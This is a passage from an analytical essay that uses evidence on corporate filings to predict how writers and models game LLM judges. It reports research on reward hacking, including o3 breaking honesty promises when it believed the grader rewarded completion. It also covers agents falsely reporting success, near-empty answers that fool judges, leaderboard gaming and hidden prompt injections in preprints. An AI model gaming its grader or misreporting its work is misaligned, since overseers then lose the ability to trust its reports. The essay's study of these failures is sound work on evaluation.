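They then compared companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, using data from 2021 to 2023. They assumed that AI was more common among the readers of companies covered by financial analysts with technical skills or degrees. After the launch, those companies' probability of issuing a forecast fell by 19.8% of the average probability, relative to other companies. The gap first appeared about one quarter after the launch. It was wider for companies with foreign operations, whose affairs are more complex and presumably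 easier for AI to get wrong. Analysts also revised their own estimates less in response to the forecasts these companies did issue.

The effect looks too large for the difference in AI use that might explain it. To justify their measure, Bertomeu and coauthors cite a survey in which 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. If analysts are similar, AI use differed only slightly between the two groups of companies' analysts. Companies with technical analysts are probably also more likely to be technology companies, whose prospects became harder to predict once ChatGPT appeared. Managers who are less sure of the future issue fewer forecasts, and analysts give those forecasts less weight, even if no one uses AI to read them. Bertomeu and coauthors accept that AI may have changed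 the companies' own risks, and describe their results as support for one mechanism among several.

The effect may also have weakened since 2023. GPT-3.5 answered from memory, while current tools can retrieve the filing and cite the passage. In the model, companies go back to reporting more when the AI reader invents less.

Cao and Chen (2025), in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (a different Cao), point out that AI can piece together a company's strategy from job postings, earnings calls and other material that looks harmless. Some companies may therefore publish less to keep their strategy from competitors, even if AI never makes anything up.

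### Filings that language models help to write

Companies use AI to draft what they publish. CommPRO cites a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute in which nearly 60% of practitioners used AI in their work, and an estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024. Such estimates depend on software that detects AI-like prose, which also flags some text that people wrote.

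Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, ran earnings calls through two commercial detectors and found that AI-like text increased in executives' prepared remarks after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. If the detectors were only picking up a new fashion in business language, the answers should have changed too.

*More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, found that managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' views relied less on AI-generated language, the opposite of what we would expect if companies used AI mainly to deceive investors. The AI-generated language was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest. Calls with more of it were associated with larger share price reactions to earnings, narrower spreads and more accurate analyst forecasts. The benefits were greater when the chief executive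 normally spoke less clearly, which suggests that AI was helping with the explanation.

The study shows that managers with a motive to mislead deliver less text that sounds like AI, but they may not be using AI less. A manager with something to hide is likely to edit a draft line by line, and heavy editing could make AI text look human to a detector. The detector would then miss AI use in the cases that matter most.

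The results for written risk disclosures are less encouraging. Esade's *When AI writes risk* summarizes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the risk factor sections of US companies' filings between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT. Many of the sentences flagged before the launch were probably false alarms, since few companies can have used such tools then. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Trading volume was lower and prices moved less after these filings.

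AI may make earnings calls clearer and risk factors less informative. On a call, an executive has particular results to explain, and a clearer script helps listeners follow them. Risk factors were already full of standard warnings, and a model that has learned from thousands of them will readily produce more. But in the risk study, the causation may run the other way. A company whose risks haven't changed has little to add to last year's text and may leave the job to AI, and investors would have ignored that filing whoever wrote it. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to find companies whose risks had demonstrably changed and check whether the AI-written sections mentioned the change.

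Small investors may be the most exposed to vague risk sections. Esade reports that filings with more AI-written risk text attracted more retail trading, although prices did not become clearly less efficient overall. Professionals can make up for a vague risk section with other sources, but someone who reads only the filing, or an AI summary of it, cannot tell which risks it omits.

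## What the filings evidence predicts about LLM judges

Companies changed their filings once they expected software to score them. If people and models that write for LLM judges respond similarly, the filings suggest seven predictions about what they will do.

Earlier research makes parts of this connection. Cao and colleagues presented their results as a large-scale case of strategic classification, in which people change their features to suit a classifier. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply an older economic theory about workers whose bosses can measure only part of the job to reward models. Neither group tested whether the patterns in filings recur with LLM judges, so the predictions are inferences, though other research supports parts of them.

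### Prediction 1: Writers adapt once they can learn the rule, and most where the score matters most

After the Loughran-McDonald word list came out, companies with large software audiences cut the words it classes as negative, and they cut more when they needed to raise money. Cao and colleagues quote Loughran and McDonald's earlier prediction that writers who know how readers use a document will probably "be circumspect and avoid negative language".

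A person can learn an LLM judge's rule from a published prompt or by submitting drafts. A model in training doesn't need this information, but its beliefs about the grader can still change its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. The copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to be honest. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training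 on scores had apparently made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader.

The prediction would be wrong if publishing a judge's criteria did not change how people wrote for it, or if people with nothing at stake changed their writing as much as those who depended on the grade.

### Prediction 2: Cheap surface features change first

In filings, formatting and individual words were the easy features to change. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for job applications. An applicant can use a language model to rewrite the style of a résumé with almost no effort, but an applicant who invents qualifications risks being caught.

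In one experiment, several language models improved 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in other occupations, with instructions not to add facts. For a product manager job, the strongest models raised the unqualified résumés to about the same scores as the unedited qualified ones. A second rewrite added little, which suggests that the easy gains soon run out. The scorer was a simple program that measured relevance to the job posting, so polish might raise an LLM judge's scores less.

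When an LLM judges writers' work, its length, layout and confident phrasing will probably change before its accuracy does. This prediction would be wrong if accuracy improved just as early. Writers will probably also replace phrases the judge penalizes with equivalent ones it doesn't. The filings support this second prediction only weakly, because the small rise in Harvard-negative words has other possible explanations. The second prediction would be wrong if penalized phrases disappeared and no equivalent phrases became more common.

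### Prediction 3: Gaming is modest where false text is costly and large where it is free

Even a large difference in software readership moved LM scores by only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the response was weaker in industries with many lawsuits. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling offers a reason, which is that a claim helps the audience tell honest senders from dishonest ones only if it is harder for the dishonest ones to make. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has removed this difference for companies that boast about their technology, because an impressive description is now about as easy to produce whether or not the technology exists.

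That goes too far for 10-Ks, where a false description can still lead to a lawsuit. It fits chatbots better, because a chatbot can write "I checked this against the sources" just as easily when it hasn't checked.

A fair test would use the same judge and the same rewards for two groups of writers, but penalize false statements in only one. If both groups inflated their scores equally, penalties for false statements would not explain the restraint in filings. The prediction would also be less credible if writers who faced no penalty moved their scores by less than companies did.

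### Prediction 4: The score loses information mainly in the features that writers gamed

Words on the Loughran-McDonald negative list lost some of their negative meaning in 10-Ks but not in managers' unscripted answers, though changes in what 10-Ks contain may partly explain this. Gaming should have this effect because readers can no longer tell writers who earned a good mark on a feature from those who merely added it.

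Gaming should do the most damage when some people do it more than others. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it, but the benefit collapsed when many did. The ranking may still have been useful then, because an equal boost for everyone leaves the order unchanged, as in the inflation model. When only some applicants add the text, the ranking partly measures who added it.

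To test the prediction, researchers could have experts and a judge grade the same texts separately for accuracy, clarity and completeness, before and after writers start optimizing. Agreement between the experts and the judge should fall most on the criteria whose features the writers gamed. The prediction might well fail for an LLM judge even if it holds for a word list. The LM list counts each category of words separately, but a confident style could raise a judge's marks for accuracy too, and agreement would then also fall on criteria that nobody had targeted.

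### Prediction 5: A better scorer buys time, and then writers adapt to it

Leippold found that GPT-3's rewrites defeated word lists but not models like BERT. GPT-4o's rewrites later changed many of FinBERT's labels. A new scorer makes the old tricks useless and new ones harder to find, but writers still benefit from finding them. Wang and Huang describe the same cycle in AI development, where developers fix one kind of gaming and another appears in an aspect of quality that nobody was monitoring.

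The filings can't show how long a better scorer would delay gaming. The LM list and BERT appeared seven years apart, and the evidence that companies adapted specifically to BERT is weak.

A more capable model isn't always a better scorer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold and found that the material shown to a judge mattered more than the choice of judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, rewrote a judge's grading instructions over six rounds and found that the changes soon stopped bringing its ratings closer to the reference scores.

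The prediction would be wrong if developers left a judge unchanged, writers optimized against it for a long time, and the judge still agreed with experts as often as it did at the start.

### Prediction 6: Helpful and harmful changes arrive together

Companies whose filings had more software readers improved the formatting and also avoided negative words. The advice companies receive is similarly mixed, but some of it is plainly good. Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* recommends replacing a vague expectation of growth with a percentage range and the reasons for it. This suits software and also gives investors a forecast they can check against later results.

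In a model, the two kinds of change arrive together because training makes a whole answer more or less probable, including parts that had nothing to do with its score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average level = covariance of ω and s.

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers open confidently, and those answers happen to be right more often. If a training step makes them 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the share of confident openings rises from 50% to 55%, even though the scorer ignores confidence.

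A test of the equation used a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a one-in-four guess, so a model that can't do the arithmetic earns more reward by following it.

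The prediction would be wrong if training against a judge usually produced only real improvement or only empty inflation. To check this, experts would need to grade the individual changes, because an overall quality score could rise while some aspects of quality got worse.

### Prediction 7: Writers leave out what the scorer would penalize

Companies whose analysts had technical backgrounds issued fewer earnings forecasts after ChatGPT's launch. The companies that issued none also later had higher earnings than companies that issued none before the launch, according to *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*. This fits the theory that companies with better news had stopped issuing forecasts, though the technology boom might also explain the higher earnings.

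A model that must answer a question can still leave out a failed test or a doubt about its method. If the judge gives lower grades to answers that disclose these problems, models should disclose them less often as training continues. The prediction would be wrong if models kept disclosing them at the same rate despite the lower grades.

Aspects of quality that the judge doesn't score may also get worse. In Wang and Huang's model, a writer divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the scorer measures only some of them. Suppose two aspects are equally important, only one is scored, and the writer responds half to the score and half to true quality. The unscored aspect then carries half as much weight for the writer as the scored one. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the writer puts 80% of the effort into the scored aspect and 20% into the other.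 Compared with an even split, which would be best, the scored aspect improves by 26%, the unscored one worsens by 37%, and total quality falls by 5%.

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues fit this prediction. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints the answers had to respect, it followed instructions less well than at the start, and got worse with each round. The problem may be worse for AI agents that use many tools, because someone has to check each tool and how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a judge's criteria can easily miss some of them.

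### How a model differs from a company as a writer

A company files four periodic reports a year, and many things besides wording affect how its share price responds. In a small training run, Soubki and colleagues made 100 updates, each using eight answers to each of 16 questions, or 12,800 scored answers in total. A company would need 3,200 years to file that many reports. More feedback should make gaming stronger, because training can then pick up weaknesses in the scorer that are too slight for a manager to notice.

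Automated search can also find weaknesses that people would never think to look for. Wahi had a program rewrite an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to the reference scores. In one early version, the program replaced all the grading criteria with meaningless filler. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the surrounding software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error dropped from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the change.

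Liability also restrains companies more than models. Joshua White, the SEC's chief economist, told Bloomberg Government that a company has to verify a disclosure and "stand behind what it says". A model can't be sued, and its developer may be liable for harm caused by a released product, but not for each answer the model writes in training. Gaming should therefore be stronger in models, unless the developer builds a penalty for false statements into the score.

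Company filings also have readers who profit from spotting misleading claims, such as a fund that sells its shares before others notice. A training run may have only one judge, and no one earns money by catching its mistakes, which should also make gaming stronger. But a developer has some advantages over a fund, each of which should make gaming weaker. It can rely less on an unreliable score without losing business to a rival reader, replace the judge quickly, or keep a second judge out of training to check the first.

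An LLM judge may share the blind spots of the model whose text it grades, particularly if both come from the same family. Language models tend to favor text that resembles their own, and a model that can't spot an error is unlikely to penalize another model for making it. Shared blind spots should make gaming more effective and also harder to detect, because the two models will agree. A hedge fund's software and a company's managers usually have less in common, although that may change as funds and companies adopt the same AI tools.

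The difference in motive is harder to judge. Managers own shares and choose their words deliberately. A model may have no comparable interest in its score, which should make gaming weaker wherever success takes planning. But training may lead a model to pursue the score deliberately. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a simplified mathematical model in which more varied training makes the trained model more likely to reason about what earns reward, because such reasoning is useful on every task, unlike a task-specific trick. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 are consistent with this, but they come from a single training run.

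### Does the analogy mislead?

A skeptic could object that the filings add nothing to our understanding of LLM judges. Most of the differences between companies and models suggest that models will game judges more, so the modest effect in 10-Ks is a poor guide to the size of the effect in training. The finance evidence is also observational and depends heavily on one date, while AI researchers can run controlled experiments in an afternoon. And Goodhart's law already predicts, without any evidence from filings, that writers will exploit a score.

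The skeptic is right that the 5% to 7% drop in negative words can't be used to forecast how far a model will inflate its grade. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to models, because it doesn't depend on motive. Wang and Huang assume only that a writer acts as if maximizing the score, and the equation that Soubki and colleagues use shows how training can produce this behavior without intent.

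Wang and Huang go too far when they claim that their model can identify in advance which scored aspects will get too much effort. They predict excess effort wherever the scorer gives an aspect more weight than it deserves. But total effort is fixed, so a slightly overweighted aspect can still lose effort to a heavily overweighted one.

The filings also support two predictions that are more specific than Goodhart's law: penalties for false text will limit the damage, and the damage will be concentrated in the gamed features. Companies writing filings have money at stake, face legal penalties, and adapt over several years. Short laboratory experiments rarely include writers in that position.

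The analogy is closest for people who write for LLM judges. A job applicant has a motive, risks something by lying and gets little feedback, much like a manager preparing a 10-K. Predictions 3 and 4 are the most useful tests of the analogy for models in training. If penalties for false text made no difference, or if the judge's grades became equally unreliable on every criterion, company filings would be a poor guide to how models behave.

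## Writing that raises a judge's score without better content

A job applicant, a researcher with a paper under review and a company releasing a chatbot usually face a fixed judge. They can't retrain it or change its instructions, only the text it receives. How much they can raise their score without improving the text's quality depends on which of its other features affect the verdict.

### How a text becomes a verdict

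An LLM judge receives the grading instructions, the question and the answers as a single prompt, and calculates how probable each possible next word is. When the instructions ask for the better of two answers, the verdict depends on whether "A" or "B" is more probable at the point where the model names a winner. Some judges write an analysis first, which becomes part of the text used to calculate the verdict, but no separate component measures quality.

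The known biases enter this sequence in different places. Length, formatting and a confident tone belong to the answer. In training data, good answers are probably longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones on average, so these features are some evidence of quality until writers add them for effect. The order of the answers comes from the software, which has to put one first. A judge may prefer text like its own because such text is more predictable to it.

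Other text in the prompt can also influence the verdict. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini score the sentiment of earnings calls from −1 to 1, using two prompts that were identical except that one added a sentence explaining that the score would help predict share returns. Scores from that prompt predicted returns better, but only for months before October 2023, when the model's training data ends. The model had apparently drawn on its training data about the companies as well as on the transcript. Telling it not to rely on later events reduced the effect but did not remove it. A sentence that a writer places inside the graded text might also influence the score.

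### Length and formatting

One way to isolate a bias is to show the judge two answers with the same content, so that the right verdict is a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built such pairs and calculated

bias = share of pairs where the judge picked the favored type − share where it picked the other.

If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter one in 10, and calls the rest ties, its length bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The table gives Soumik's results for five judges. The last column comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which showed judges ordinary pairs of answers in both orders. A judge with no order bias would score 50% in that column.

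| Judge | Bias toward formatted text | Bias toward longer text | Wins for the favored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 54.5% |

Formatting had the largest effect overall. Four of the five judges strongly favored answers with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose with the same information. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is only approximate because the sample was so small, but these judges seem to favor formatting much more than human readers do.

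Three judges tended to prefer the longer answers, which were about 2.8 times as long as the shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had small negative values, but these could be chance, since sampling error can reach 0.14 with only 50 pairs. Neither of these two judges clearly rewarded padding, which goes against the part of Prediction 2 about writers adding length early.

All five judges also rewarded real completeness, choosing the full version 88% to 100% of the time when Soumik cut off the end of an answer. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models therefore reward a writer both for adding missing steps and for adding filler. A writer who tries longer drafts and keeps whichever scores best will end up adding some of both, in line with Prediction 6.

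Norman and colleagues are much more optimistic about length, concluding that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including the five in the table and newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They warn, however, that they tested only one set of instructions, with the models' reasoning switched off.

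Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, where the longer one in a pair may be better or worse. Even a fair judge would show a positive correlation if longer answers tended to be better, and a judge that liked padding could show none if they tended to be worse. Soumik's test is smaller but holds the content constant, so it comes closer to showing what padding a text would do to its score. Length bias has probably shrunk in some models, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, also found that length still matters, and that these judges were more vulnerable to it than to order.

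### Order, tone and familiar text

There is stronger evidence that judges have become less sensitive to the order of the answers. Earlier studies found that swapping the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured this for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on a benchmark of everyday requests and 17% on a harder one with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its favored position only 50.4% of the wins. But some newer models favored one position more than the older GPT-4o did, including GPT-5.4 at 58.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 59.4%.

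Soumik called order bias negligible in all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave one position 62.5% of the wins in the other study. The studies probably disagree because Soumik used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order matters more when the answers differ and the judge has to compare them. Writers rarely control the order, so this bias mostly adds luck to their results.

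A judge's consistent bias is easier to exploit than its random errors, because a writer who discovers the bias can use it every time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the strongest order bias of the 21 judges, with 69.2% of wins going to one position. It also had the highest repeatability score, 0.992 out of 1, so a developer who checked only whether the judge gave the same verdict twice would have rated it the best of the group.

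*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident, authoritative tone among the features that judges reward even when the content is wrong. The size of this effect would be easy to measure by giving a judge hedged and confident versions of the same wrong answer. It matters because confident wording is as easy to add as formatting and does more harm. Unlike adding bullet points, removing "possibly" from a doubtful claim misleads readers about the facts, just as it does in a 10-K.

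Judges also still favor familiar text. *MM-JudgeBias* compared the average scores that three recent models gave to their own and each other's answers, and found that the models tended to favor their own. These averages can mislead because a strong model may deserve the high score it gives itself. In Soumik's comparison of answers by Gemini and Claude, judges did not consistently favor answers from their own model family. Researchers would need to check whether a judge favors its own answers more than human experts favor those same answers to separate bias from merit.

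A trick that works on one judge will often work on others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that nine leading judges provided about as much independent information as two, because they made many of the same mistakes. The standard formula for correlated votes implies that their errors had an average correlation of about 0.44. A writer who doesn't know which model will grade the text can therefore practice on a different one and keep much of the benefit.

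### Where judges and people disagree

The best judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with people on about 85% of everyday pairs in which the person had a preference. That sounds reassuring, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge scored only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between this score and the 85% agreement figure to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But at that chance rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap seems to come from pairs that people considered equal, which the 85% figure leaves out. At the same chance rate, a kappa of about 0.5 corresponds to agreement on two thirds of all pairs, close to the 71% that Soumik's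 best judge achieved with ties included.

Judges thus often pick a winner where people see none. Surface changes can help a writer most in these close cases, where a little formatting may decide the verdict. Newer judges leave less room for this on questions with an objectively correct answer, where kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

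Some judges have passed answers that contained no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. They tested ten responses on five question sets, three of them mathematical. The responses were nearly empty, so every "yes" was an error. The table shows the average error rate across all combinations of response and question set, and the rate for the worst combination.

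| Judge | Average error rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model failed about five times as often as the 7-billion one. The usual check would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed almost perfectly with human graders on 500 ordinary responses (kappa of 0.88). Those responses were real attempts at the questions and, like Loughran and McDonald's early filings, came from writers who weren't trying to exploit the scorer.

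When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. With the question included, the model may have been solving the problem itself and confirming the correct answer without properly checking the response. Leaving out the question also brought the rate below 5% on three of the other four sets, but on the fourth, a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Retraining a judge on empty answers labeled as wrong brought its error rate close to zero on all five sets.

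These judges are no longer the newest, but later research found related weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which researchers added realistic words or symbols to wrong answers. Judges based on Llama accepted 27.5% to 58% of these answers, while those based on Qwen and Gemma accepted at most 23%. Additions found by an automated search worked far better, but they show what a determined attacker could achieve rather than what an ordinary writer would stumble on. Judges can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

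The results fit one half of Prediction 3, that effects will be large where nothing discourages false text. An empty answer takes no effort to write, and with the weakest judges it usually turned a fail into a pass. The results don't test the other half, because nobody in the experiment faced a penalty for submitting an empty answer.

Judges have a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined how judges rated agents that failed and admitted it, and agents that failed but reported success. A judge should rate a false report of success at least as harshly as an honest failure. But when one of each was picked at random, the honest agent got the worse rating 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions.

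The judges took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job, even if none of the actions had changed anything. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification didn't help. The problem also persisted on a benchmark where agents write no closing message, so persuasive wording isn't the only cause. This is a form of length bias, and it leads an honest agent to score lower than a busy one.

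### Public leaderboards

Chatbot developers have strong reasons to care about public rankings, which influence customers, investors and the press. Length strongly affected scores on AlpacaEval, one of the first automatic leaderboards, where GPT-4 compared each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that the same model's win rate was about 23% when it was asked to be brief and 64% when it was asked to be wordy. AlpacaEval then introduced a correction for length, so those figures no longer apply.

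On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the best-known leaderboard since then, visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a chatbot that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. Developers face the same incentives as any other writer who depends on a score, even though the judges here are people rather than LLMs.

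Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that companies could test many versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google.

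Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference was noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a company benefits from this noise when it publishes only the higher score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. It would be expected to win 53% of contests instead of 50%, which could be enough to move a model up several places.

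The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. Arena's estimate is more convincing for gains that come purely from luck, because new votes correct those.

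New votes don't correct for a style that voters like. Singh and colleagues submitted two slightly different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may again be luck, but part may be a real difference in appeal. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, which is true if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful. But choosing a version by its votes can't separate helpful changes from empty ones that voters like, so it brings in both, consistent with Prediction 6.

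When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it used a different version for the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this experimental version ranked second with long, expressive answers full of emoji, while the public version was more concise and lacked that style. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one as experimental but had not explained that the public model was different. A Meta vice president denied that the company had trained on benchmarks. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit".

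This is good evidence for Prediction 2, because the leaderboard version stood out for length and style, the easiest features to change. The private tests also fit Prediction 1, that there is more adaptation where more depends on the score, but this evidence is weaker. Large companies develop more models and so have more to test, and Singh and colleagues suspect that smaller developers didn't know about the option of private testing. Arena says its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

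Developers can also benefit from training on voting data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of it and tested the model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions that an LLM judge grades. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the gain may not carry over to its own rankings, but the use of an LLM judge makes the result more relevant to writers who face one.

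Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public version. It had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. It also started removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in a new kind of contest that begins in the middle of a conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, which suggests that human graders also have versions of order bias and a preference for the familiar.

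Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit companies to about three versions at a time and to publish every score. A company that shows an unreleased model on the leaderboard must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. This would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, though a company could still release the chattier version to everyone.

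In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that goes beyond votes by counting behavior, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to ask again. These signals are harder to influence with style alone, but something still has to score them. In October Arena replaced simple rules for detecting an agent's failed commands with an LLM judge because the rules had misclassified some commands, and many models' scores shifted.

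### Papers and job applications

Some authors began writing for LLM graders once they suspected that peer reviewers were pasting papers into chatbots. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favorably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. People reading the papers would not normally see the instructions, but software that extracted the text would pass them to the model in the same sequence as the reviewer's request, and the model may act on either.

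One author defended the hidden instructions as a check on lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. But a hidden request for praise is a poor check, because it exposes a reviewer only if someone notices its effect, and otherwise helps the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, declared that hiding such instructions to obtain a favorable review was scientific misconduct.

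The episode fits Prediction 1, since authors adapted to a reader they believed they had. Seventeen papers are a tiny fraction of preprints, even though adding a hidden sentence takes seconds. That is consistent with Prediction 3, since authors risk their reputations if someone finds the sentence. But people searching for hidden instructions find only the kinds they look for, and a count of papers doesn't show whether any of them got better reviews.

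A better test would compare ordinary changes in writing between conferences that allow reviewers to use language models and conferences that forbid it. If authors write for LLM graders, then after the rules diverged, papers submitted to the permissive conferences should have gained more of the features that judges reward. Cao and colleagues used this difference-in-differences design for filings.

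Research on hiring offers better comparisons. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumés came from the same model that did the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. This preference for familiar text rewards applicants who correctly guess which model an employer uses. If many do, equally qualified applicants who write their own résumés fall behind.

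The résumé experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Baxi and colleagues partly support Prediction 2, because rewording that added no qualifications could improve an applicant's score or ranking. In all three studies the researchers edited the résumés themselves, so they measured what applicants could gain from rewording, not how applicants actually write. An employer could learn more by telling a random half of its applicants that a language model will screen them, then comparing how the two halves write and how many of their claims their references confirm.

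## What happens when a model is trained against its grader

Job applicants and conference authors usually get only a few tries at a judge, but a model in training writes for its scorer many thousands of times, and each round of scores changes how it writes in the next. AI researchers usually call this scorer a grader, whether it is a reward model, an LLM judge or a verifier.

### How a habit spreads without intent

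Suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of a hundred because some of its training text contains flattery. If those answers tend to score a little higher than its other answers to the same questions, the training algorithm makes flattery slightly more likely. This can happen even if the developer doesn't know that flattery raises scores and the model has no information about the grader.

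The speed depends on how common the habit is and how well it scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, takes its approach from population genetics:

gain in log-weight per batch = k × π × A.

Here π is the share of answers that show the habit, A is how far those answers score above the group's average (in standard deviations), and k is a constant of the training recipe. The log-weight is the model's tendency toward the habit on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

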